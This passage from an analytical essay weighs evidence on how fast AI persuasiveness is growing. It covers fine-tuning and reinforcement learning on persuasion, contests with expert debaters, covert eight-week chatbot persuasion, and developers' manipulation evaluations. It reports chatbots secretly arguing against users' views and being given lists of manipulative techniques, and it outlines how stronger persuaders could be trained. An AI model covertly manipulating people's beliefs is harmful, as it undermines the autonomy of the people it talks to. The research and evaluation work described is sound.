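*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that separated the stages of post-training. The researchers began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which made it compliant. They then fine-tuned it on arguments for and against various claims. Finally, they used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that changed a reader's rating more.

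The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read personalised texts on ten political issues from one of the three resulting models or from GPT-4, or to read neutral texts. The average attitude change, in the units of the study's own scale, was:

| Text | Attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on arguments | 0.178 |
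| The same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments raised attitude change by 73% compared with the conspiracy-trained model. The persuasive effect, defined above relative to the neutral text, rose from 0.046 to 0.122, a factor of more than two and a half. This ratio is very imprecise because the smaller effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

Imitation thus appears to work here, although it failed in the *Levers* experiments. The Llama models in those experiments could already hold an ordinary conversation, whereas a model just trained on conspiracy websites may have needed to learn how to write a focused argument. The fine-tuning data paired claims with arguments, and Dalmiere and colleagues do not report selecting the arguments by how well they had worked. Their 73% is therefore evidence that examples of argument help a badly prepared model,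 but not that training on measured persuasion helps.

Preference optimisation was the only stage that used measured attitude change, and it added just 0.007. A 95% interval calculated from the published averages runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the true gain could be nearly as large as the 0.076 from fine-tuning. The poor result is plausibly due to noise, because the researchers scored each argument by the change in a reader's rating, which is a weak indicator of which of two arguments is better. They also drew the preference pairs from the data they had already used for fine-tuning, which left less to learn.

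There are other reasons to be cautious about the experiment. GPT-4 had no effect, although GPT-4 Turbo was clearly persuasive in the larger study of single messages. In a supplementary analysis, the preference-optimised model was less persuasive than the fine-tuned one for readers of every starting attitude, which is hard to reconcile with its slightly higher average. The researchers also did not preregister the study. The experiment is weak evidence either way on whether feedback about persuasion helps.

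### Practising on simulated people

If a computer could play the persuadee realistically, most of the obstacles to checking persuasion would disappear. A simulated persuadee answers in seconds, and developers can run thousands at once. They can also reset it and try 16 different replies on the same simulated person, which lets them compare the replies without differences between people obscuring the result. A chatbot could also test its drafts on a simulation of the person it was talking to, which would supply the run-time check that persuasion lacks. The number of checks would then grow with computing budgets rather than survey budgets, and models might improve at persuasion about as fast as they do at coding.

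Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model chose one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support, and the smaller model was rewarded for moving it towards support. Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average movement from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. That was close to the 0.44 points achieved by Llama 3.3 70B without this training, but far below DeepSeek-R1's 1.27. When the persuader sent only one message, training made almost no difference.

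The trained model also did better against persuadees it had not practised on. Movement rose from 1.34 to 1.67 when Mistral 7B played the persuadee and from 0.80 to 0.87 when Qwen2.5 7B did, using the more successful of two training algorithms in each case. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the model learned more than the quirks of one persuadee. But the choice of persuadee mattered much more than the training. The same untrained persuader moved Mistral six times as far as Llama, so at most one of the two can resemble people in how far it moves.

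Cheng and You did not test whether the trained model persuades people better. They asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and these reviewers generally found the simulated persuadee's changes of position reasonable. This does not show that a real person would have reacted the same way.

A simulation can also supply a score at every turn. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the simulated persuadee writes its visible reply and then answers hidden questions about its beliefs, and the persuader is rewarded for the change in those beliefs since the previous turn. In the simulation, training on these rewards produced better persuaders than rewarding only the final outcome. Real people would find such questioning tiresome, and it might change how the conversation went. The method therefore offers the continuous reward on Wei's list that surveys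 cannot easily provide, as long as the simulated beliefs change as real people's do.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that they often do not. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. The researchers asked eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply would change their mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best.

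Half the replies were successful, so these simulated persuadees have J between 0.08 and 0.18 in Rad and colleagues' equation. That is higher than the 0.04 calculated earlier for a single rating by a real person, although the replies in the Reddit pairs may differ by more than the 2 points assumed in that calculation. A second human reader would also often disagree with the original poster, which makes the target noisy. The low agreement alone would therefore not make the simulations useless for training.

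Their repeated errors are a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues found that replies with content unlike the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A persuader trained on them would learn to stay close to what the persuadee had already written, and more training would strengthen this tendency. Testing it on another simulated persuadee might not reveal the mistake, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Cheng and You's tests on other models are therefore less reassuring.

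In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. When the models were given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no detectable bias in their average final view. Without that starting view, the models failed, and describing the person's demographics and personality did not reliably help.

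Even when the models were given the right starting views, their simulated views changed more often than people's did, though by smaller amounts, and they could not rank the comments by how convincing people found them. The ranking failure matters most for training. Unlike the AI reviewers of freelance work, which were too generous, these simulated persuadees can get the average right while still ranking the comments incorrectly. The people in Pohl and colleagues' experiment also disagreed a great deal about which comments were convincing, so there may have been little common ranking to predict.

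Better simulations may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated persuadee with an explicit network of connected beliefs, and reports how real people's beliefs changed during conversations. An AI judge scored the simulated persuadee's human-likeness at 81, compared with 65 for a language model playing a person. A naive persuader made progress against the plain language model (+0.076) but lost ground against the structured one (−0.069). The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on the simulation, and the AI judge's human-likeness scores do not establish which ranking is right.

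The reward model in the *Levers* experiments is the most encouraging precedent because it partially simulates a persuadee. It predicted both what people would say next and how far their views would shift. It was trained on tens of thousands of real reactions, and the replies it selected were more persuasive, at least for the Llama models. Developers who take this approach would still have to survey people, but mainly to check the simulation. Testing whether the reply it selects is 2 points more persuasive than an alternative takes about 3,100 people. Developers would also have to repeat such tests during training because, as the persuader improves, its replies will differ from those the simulation was trained on.

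## How persuasive frontier models became without a known persuasion target

Most people who talk to an AI use a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, and no developer has said that it trains these models on measured changes in people's opinions. If the models persuade very well anyway, it may matter little how easily anyone can check persuasion, because general progress would be enough to improve it. A model that knows more and explains it more clearly should argue better for a congestion charge, even if nobody measured attitudes while training it.

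*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in both their interest and the persuader's, and show them the evidence. For example, a model that understands pensions could find a change that saves a customer money and earns the bank a fee, and explain it to the customer. Binder concludes that rational persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI can be, and that this bound rises with intelligence. The argument works best where interests overlap, so a driver who would lose money from a congestion charge may need some other kind of persuasion.

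The forecast already allowed for spillover, at a third to a half of the pace of directly trained skills. In the rival account, spillover explains nearly all of the gain in persuasiveness, so persuasiveness should follow general ability closely, both over time and from one model to another.

Commercial models may still have had a persuasion target, however, since companies disclose little about their post-training. Much of that training uses human ratings, and a rater who prefers the more convincing of two answers unintentionally gives the model a faint signal about persuasion. Strong persuasion by these models is therefore evidence for spillover only if such signals contributed little.

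### Contests with expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues released their comparison of AI with expert humans in June 2026 and revised it in November. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The researchers used six commercial models as AI persuaders, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and steered them with prompts alone.

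In the first three experiments, persuadees discussed one of ten UK policies by text with a human or an AI, without being told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
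| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with an AI coach | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues, and the best performers in every expert group could win up to £1,000. AI still beat each group by a larger margin than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random laypeople.

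None of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI average, but an exceptional persuader could have gone unnoticed because debaters had only about 20 conversations each in the first experiment. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, one debater's average has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The AI also had an advantage unrelated to general ability, because measurements of persuasion had shaped its instructions, even if they had not shaped the model. Its prompt told it to provide information, which had been the most persuasive of eight strategies in the *Levers* experiments, which measured persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations. The humans got no feedback on how persuasive they had been until the coaching.

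The fourth experiment used real money. Persuadees talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) is larger than the 10.8 pence Clark quoted from the June version in *Import AI 462*. The AI made people 6 percentage points more likely to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

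Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donations. Canvassers also usually work face to face, but here they had to type. About four and a half months later, when the persuadees received a new £1 to divide, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The experiment does establish that the AI's lead is not confined to ratings on a scale, which was in doubt after the petition experiments because changes in attitudes and actions were barely correlated.

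### Campaign advertisements and a comparison over time

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with campaign advertisements, another professional product. Its 19,145 American participants discussed either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The study measured whether each participant supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so its effects are shares of people and can't be compared with points on a 0–100 scale.

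In August 2025, four models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. For arguments against the higher minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The 5.9 is an estimate because the minimum wage advertisement failed to load. Chen, Kalla and Le took the advertisement's 9.7-point effect from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match their new sample. The models' 13.6-point effect was larger than both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

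That earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in a similar setting. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability are making models substantially more politically persuasive. They note that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025.

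They repeated the experiment in November 2025 with newer models, but they also changed the task, so the raw figures cannot show whether models improved. In August, every chatbot argued for the immigration policy or against the minimum wage, whatever the participant thought. In November, it argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4, the only model in both waves, fell from 18.8 to 12.0 points on immigration and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage.

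Grok 4 can still serve as a fixed point. If the change of task affected all models about equally, progress should appear as a growing lead over Grok 4:

| Lead over Grok 4 (pp) | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November | Immigration, August | Immigration, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

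All six leads grew, by an average of 3.0 points on the minimum wage and 2.8 on immigration. I distrust this evidence because the margin of error on the minimum-wage average is about 4 points either way.

The comparison would also be misleading if arguing against people's views handicapped Grok more than the other models. If we take the comparison at face value, one generation of models added about 3 points.

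General ability is a poor guide to which model persuades best at a given moment. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test across many subjects. But it was close to GPT-4.1 in persuasiveness in August, and was the least persuasive model on average in November. According to Clark, the strongest persuaders in the expert comparison were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, so even Opus 4.1 beat the newer GPT-5.4. Such reversals should be rare if spillover from general ability explained nearly everything. They fit better with the explanation suggested by the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, that developers' post-training choices matter a great deal, whatever their purpose.

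### What the number of claims explains

One proposed mechanism for spillover is that models persuade by supplying checkable factual claims. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that in the *Levers* experiments, the number of these claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. In the expert comparison, AI's lead over humans was no longer distinguishable from zero once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims. Developers train and test factual recall for other reasons, so this mechanism would let persuasion improve without being checked directly.

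Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information prompt, word for word, and got a conflicting result. Across all models, the prompt was no better than a plain instruction to persuade. In November it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the prompt in August.

Chen, Kalla and Le then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant phone a representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 made unusually many of them under the plain prompt. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the participant already seems convinced, in which case the call to action is a result of persuasion. The researchers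 warn against treating these associations as causal.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. One uses a 1 to 5 rating of how prominent evidence is and the other a count of claims, and a chatbot can make many claims without citing anything. The 44% also describes differences between conditions, whereas the strategy ratings mostly reflect differences between conversations within a condition. The GPT results do rule out the idea that telling any model to use more facts makes it more persuasive.

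### Skill or throughput

Models also write far faster than people. In the expert comparison, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Random laypeople had an effect of 4.7 points, the limited AI about 9.7, and the unlimited AI in the same experiment about 13.8. So the AI keeps roughly 55% of its lead over laypeople when it can't write more or faster than a person, and the rest depends on that extra volume and speed. At human pace, these models persuade about as well as coached champions.

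The models do not seem to use each fact better than the champion debaters do. Judging by the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, the coached debaters made between 4 and 5 checkable claims per conversation. They were just as persuasive as the limited AI, which made 12. Something else they did, perhaps choosing the right point or answering an objection, must have made up for having fewer facts.

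Part of the throughput effect may come from how people treat machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. In the expert comparison, slowing the AI down made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, which may have encouraged persuadees to argue back. This could explain some of the lost 4.2 points.

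Faster writing cannot explain the growth in persuasiveness, since chatbots in 2023 could already write faster than anyone can read. Newer models may write more, though. The median chatbot in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments wrote 614 words per conversation in August and 757 in November, an increase of 23%.

Comparing messages of a fixed length would separate skill from volume, and the little evidence available shows no clear gain in skill. In the *Levers* experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its 200-word message. The difference was 2.94 points, which implies an effect of about 7.2 points for the message. The same calculation gives about 6.9 points for a message from the larger GPT-4.5. The two comparisons may not have used the same issues, and both models are now old.

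Reading time also limits how much an AI can gain by adding claims. At 294 words a turn for 6.5 turns, a persuadee reads about 1,900 words, which takes 8 minutes at a typical 240 words a minute. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If each tripling of claims adds the same amount, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the same density, that is nearly 6,000 words, or 25 minutes of reading in a conversation that typically lasted 14. The limited AI wrote more densely, with a claim every 29 words compared with every 52 for the unlimited one. Matching that density would fit about 65 claims into the same 1,900 words and add perhaps 2 points. Further progress would then have to come from choosing better claims, and identifying those requires the expensive comparisons that make persuasion hard to check.

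### Why passing people is not a growth rate

Suppose persuasiveness starts at S₀ and rises by r points a year. It passes a human level H after

t = (H − S₀) / r

years. A single crossing date fits any growth rate, given a suitable starting point. A model that started just below the debaters and barely improved would pass them as surely as one that started far below and improved quickly.

No one knows when AI became as persuasive as elite debaters. GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, had an effect of 8.5 points in the *Levers* experiments, about the same as the elite debaters' 8.3 in the later experiments. The issues and the length of the conversations differed, so this does not show that GPT-3.5 would have matched the debaters. But AI may have reached their level well before the later experiments began in October 2025.

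Comparing the two projects gives a rough rate of improvement. The best model of early 2025 had an effect of 11.8 points without a reward model, and the AI average in the first two expert experiments was 13.9, a gain of about 2 points in roughly a year. The true gain could be smaller, because the later conversations were longer and debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively. A gain of this size is compatible with the forecast of small steps, and also with a version of the spillover account in which general progress brings only modest gains in persuasion. It does not support the idea that persuasiveness is growing as fast as the time horizons for software.

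### The same ability in other settings

All these figures come from people who agreed to a conversation and then faced an open attempt to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

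Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two answers. The experiment shows that the setting can change the result far more than a new generation of models does. It does not show that a covert argument is weaker than an open one of the same length, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, and the open conversation came at the end, when its effect had little time to fade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast, in which models shifted opinions when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they simply gave information.

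Outside experiments, the first difficulty is getting people to talk to the AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of whom replied. Even if everyone who replied moved by 14 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would be about a quarter of a point.

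Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check, and cites the lack of visible effects in elections as evidence that it has not. The midterm evidence is weak because most of the AI spending went on advertisements rather than conversations, and a party can do badly for many reasons. Low reply rates are also weak evidence of how well a model argues once someone replies. But they matter if persuasion includes winning attention and trust over months, which nobody has a quick way to check.

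### Which came first

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Others have guessed that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because mathematics gives quick feedback and evolution has had a long time to make people good at persuading one another.

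The two forecasts are compatible because mathematics could come first, persuasion second and general intelligence last. Whether either has been right so far depends on what counts as superhuman persuasion.

If it means beating experts in short text conversations, AI had done so by May 2026 at the latest, and general superintelligence had not arrived. This supports Altman's order, although nobody can say whether the gap was "well before" until the second event happens. It counts against the forecast that mathematics would be far ahead. In December 2025, while the expert experiments were under way, the best models still failed most FrontierMath problems. (A single mathematician would fail most of them too, so it is hard to say which skill was superhuman first.)

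A broader definition of persuasion leads to the opposite conclusion. Linch includes building relationships, holding attention and shaping what large groups believe, and in October 2026 rated AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. By November, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Under this definition, AI is clearly more advanced in mathematics than in persuasion, and Altman's forecast is still unresolved.

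Neither verdict is strong evidence about verifiability. The broad verdict agrees with verifier's law, but the evolutionary argument leads to the same order without relying on verifiability. If people are unusually good at persuasion and unusually bad at mathematics, a machine that improved equally fast at both would surpass them at mathematics first.

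## What evidence would overturn the forecast

An "intermediate" rating for persuasion can seem to fit any result. If the next models are slightly more persuasive than the last, a defender of the forecast can say it predicted slow progress. If they are much more persuasive, the defender can say persuasion must have been easier to check than it looked, and move it up the verifiability scale.

The forecast is hard to test as it stands, because it predicts that persuasion will improve at a fraction of the pace of directly trained skills but doesn't say by how many percentage points. Forecasters can fix this by specifying, before the data arrive, a range of growth rates, a measure of persuasion and a comparison with people.

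The measure could be the average persuasive effect, on a 0–100 attitude scale, of one text conversation with UK adults about a fixed list of issues. A reasonable forecast for general-purpose models without persuasion training is a gain of 0.5 to 2.5 points a year, averaged over three years. The lower figure is the gain expected from model scale alone if pre-training compute only doubled each year. The upper figure allows for fourfold annual growth in compute, an equal contribution from better algorithms and some margin. Published experiments suggest a gain of roughly 2 points a year, which is within this range, so only models released after the forecast is fixed can properly test it.

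For scale, 5 points separated random laypeople from coached elite debaters in the comparison of AI with expert humans. AI would take two years to improve by that much at 2.5 points a year, and ten years at 0.5. The human comparison also helps detect a ceiling on how far people can be persuaded, provided that researchers limit one group of chatbots to human length and speed. If those chatbots stop improving while human persuaders still gain from coaching, people could have been persuaded further, and something other than a ceiling must explain the stall.

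### The trend across successive models

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to models from several years, testing all the models in the same month, on the same issues and with the same prompt. The forecast is a gain within the range above. If models without persuasion training clearly gain more than 2.5 points a year, general progress is enough by itself, and the premise that spillover does not outweigh the quality of checks is false. Growth near zero would also refute the forecast, which assumes that spillover produces a minimum rate of growth. It would not refute verifier's law, because nobody had trained these models on persuasion. The growing leads over Grok 4 in 2025 are weak evidence that persuasiveness is rising, but they are too noisy to show how fast.

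With the 20-point spread in ratings assumed earlier, the number of people needed to detect a gain of 1 point between two models a year apart is

n = 2 × 7.85 × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300 per group

That requires about 12,600 people and, at £2.80 per conversation, would cost about £35,000. Comparing models released over a longer period would cost less. If researchers test four models released a year apart, the oldest and newest should differ by 3 points, and about 630 people per model would be enough to detect the slope.

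However, this calculation assumes that each model is typical of its year. The five commercial models in the *Levers* experiments differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and recruiting more people would not reduce that variation. One unusually persuasive model could therefore be mistaken for a trend. To account for this, the test needs about five models from each of the four years, with roughly 430 people per model. That comes to about 8,500 people and £24,000, far less than the cost of training a leading model.

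Companies withdraw old models, so a comparison that starts with models from 2023 may have to rely on those with public weights. Old models were also trained before recent events, which puts them at a disadvantage on any issue where the facts have since changed. Researchers should therefore choose issues on which a well-informed argument from 2023 would still be well informed.

### Why published studies from different years are no substitute

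Plotting published effects against the date of each study can mislead, because studies differ in their issues, participants, instructions and scales, and these differences can change the measured effect more than a year's progress does.

Grok 4's results fell when its task changed. Chen and colleagues, who compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, also found that the direction of the argument mattered. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2% of a policy's opponents to support it but only 11.8% of supporters to abandon it, and the other three models showed the same imbalance. Comparisons between even closely matched samples are fragile. Participants in the earlier advertisement experiment differed only slightly from the new ones in their recorded characteristics, yet reweighting for those differences cut the advertisement's estimated effect by more than a third.

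Suppose that differences between studies shift each study's result by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting a gain of 1 point a year would then take about ten annual studies, however many people each one recruited.

If researchers can't test all the models at once, they can include one old model in every round as a fixed point, like Grok 4 in 2025. A model with public weights is the safest choice, because its developer can't change or withdraw it. The comparison could still mislead if people become more resistant to one style of argument.

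### What developers track

Whether anyone sees the trend depends partly on what AI companies measure. Google DeepMind has come closest to publishing a regular series of measurements. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One level, for harmful manipulation, covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. The April 2026 version keeps this level but labels it exploratory and open to substantial change.

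Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

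This is weak evidence about growth in persuasiveness. Even if each model were tested on 421 people, as many as talked to a chatbot in the study, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 4 points, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. If persuasiveness grew by 1 point a year, a difference that large would take four years to develop.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled on average from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and they conclude that the newer model is probably more persuasive but that the experiment had too few participants to show it. They are right that a non-significant difference is not evidence of no difference. But some of the error bars span almost the whole chart, so the doubling is only weak evidence that persuasiveness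 rose.

In the next result, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the maximum odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. (If 20% of the people who read flashcards changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47% of those who talked to the chatbot did.) A maximum is a poor statistic for following a trend because it is whichever of several noisy estimates happened to be highest.

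The series also has gaps. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment only when a new model is materially more capable. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) therefore relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and gives no new figure for manipulation. This is reasonable when the aim is to check whether a model has crossed a danger line, because a model far below the line doesn't need precise measurement. Tracking a trend, however, requires precision at every point. Google DeepMind (2026) also plans to keep refining its methods, which may improve the tests but will make old and new results harder to compare.

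Other developers have been less consistent. OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and chose to handle the risk through usage rules and misuse investigations. In 2024, Anthropic compared short arguments written by several generations of Claude and found each generation more persuasive than the one before. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

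The UK AI Security Institute is well placed to run the trend test because it has tested more than 30 leading systems and plans regular editions of its trends report. It would need to plot persuasion against release date instead of compute. It would also need to name the models, which it does not do now, so that others could check the trend against their own results.

### Better and worse feedback for the same model

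The trend test cannot show why persuasiveness changes. For that, researchers could train copies of one base model with the same method and amount of computation, and vary only the feedback:

- attitude changes from 50,000 real conversations;
- attitude changes from 5,000 of those conversations;
- all 50,000 conversations, with the attitude changes shuffled among people who discussed the same issue;
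- attitude changes reported by simulated persuadees.

Shuffling the opinion changes among conversations on the same issue keeps the conversations and the issue's average change intact, but breaks the link between what the chatbot wrote and how much the person's opinion changed. A reward model trained on the shuffled data can still learn what a normal conversation looks like and reject incoherent replies, but it cannot learn which replies persuade. The researchers would have to shuffle or drop thumbs-up ratings too, because the ratings contain some of the same information.

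The forecast is that the model trained with 50,000 real outcomes will persuade best, followed by the one with 5,000, and that shuffled outcomes will help least. If shuffled outcomes worked as well as real ones, the premise that AI improves faster with better checks would fail for persuasion. The gains would have come from something else in the training, such as the general ability of the reward model. The 2.32-point gain for the Llama models favours the forecast, but that result had no shuffled-outcome control.

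If half of that gain came from the attitude data, the difference between real and shuffled outcomes would be 1.16 points, and detecting it would take about 4,700 people per group. Comparing 50,000 outcomes with 5,000 would take about 25,000 people per group if ten times the data added only half a point. Finding no difference in that comparison would be weak evidence against the forecast unless the experiment was very large.

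### A well-funded attempt at the frontier

No published experiment has trained a model on real changes of mind with a leading developer's resources. A million scored conversations would cost about £2.8 million in participant payments, so money is a smaller obstacle than recruitment. People in the *Levers* experiments took part 1.8 times each on average, and at that rate a million conversations would require about 550,000 people.

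The forecast is that such training would add more than 2.5 points to a frontier model's effect, which is more than a year of general progress at the top of the range. After that, gains should slow. Testing for a 2.5-point gain takes only about 1,000 people per group.

One way the forecast could fail is that the training adds almost nothing. Two tests can help show why. Before training, the developer should test whether the reward model predicts the reactions of people it was not trained on, and whether the frontier model's own replies still vary in how persuasive they are. If the replies hardly differ and even the best human persuaders cannot do better, there is no headroom left, and the premise that headroom does not outweigh the checks is false. If the replies differ a great deal and the reward model can distinguish them, but reinforcement learning still fails, that is evidence against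 the link between better checks and faster improvement.

In the second case, the gains are large and cheap and show no sign of slowing. Suppose the first 100,000 outcomes cost £280,000 and added 5 points, and each further 100,000 added another 5 until scores reached the top of the scale. Persuasion would then have improved slowly only because nobody had spent a modest sum on it, and the premise that investment does not outweigh the checks would be false.

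Existing results leave both possibilities open. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive, but the most persuasive conversations suggest that several more points were possible. A company that sells products or raises money through chatbots could run this test on its own customers, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### Other tasks with noisy checks

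Persuasion could be a special case, so the forecast also needs testing on other tasks. If verifiability determines how fast AI improves at a task, AI should improve at similar rates on tasks whose checks are equally noisy and expensive. Tutoring is a good task to compare, since a test can measure what a pupil learned from a lesson, but pupils differ and each lesson needs a new pupil. Forecasting events is another, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was sensible.

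Researchers would have to choose the tasks by the cost, delay and accuracy of checking them, before looking at models' progress. They could then measure how long models take to improve from an ordinary person's level to an expert's on each task. The gap between those levels is an imperfect unit, because it is larger in some fields than in others, but it works for comparing tasks that have no common scale.

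The forecast is that AI will improve at similar rates on tasks with similar checks, and more slowly on tasks with worse checks. If rates of improvement varied as much among tasks with similar checks as between tasks with good checks and tasks with bad ones, the premise that better checks bring faster improvement would fail. A handful of tasks is too few to test this, because detecting a correlation of 0.6 between the quality of checks and the rate of improvement takes about 20.

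The existing evidence is divided. Freelance projects judged by people have improved at least as fast as automatically scored software, which counts against the premise. Google DeepMind's results support it. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, while the manipulation experiment found no significant difference. From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, the average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, while the maximum odds ratio for belief change stayed at 3.6. These comparisons usefully test the same models on both kinds of task. But automatic scoring can detect small gains on the cybersecurity and research tasks, while the manipulation experiment can detect only large ones, so persuasion would look stagnant even if it were improving steadily.

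The arrival of reasoning models allows a test that doesn't require measuring persuasion and other skills in the same units. On the three measures where Epoch AI found an acceleration, reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and faster growth afterwards. If the cause was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, persuasion should show a much smaller break in its trend at the same time. An equally sharp break would mean that training on mathematics and code improves persuasion nearly as much as it improves those skills, and that this spillover matters more than whether persuasion itself can be checked. The test needs several models from before late 2024.

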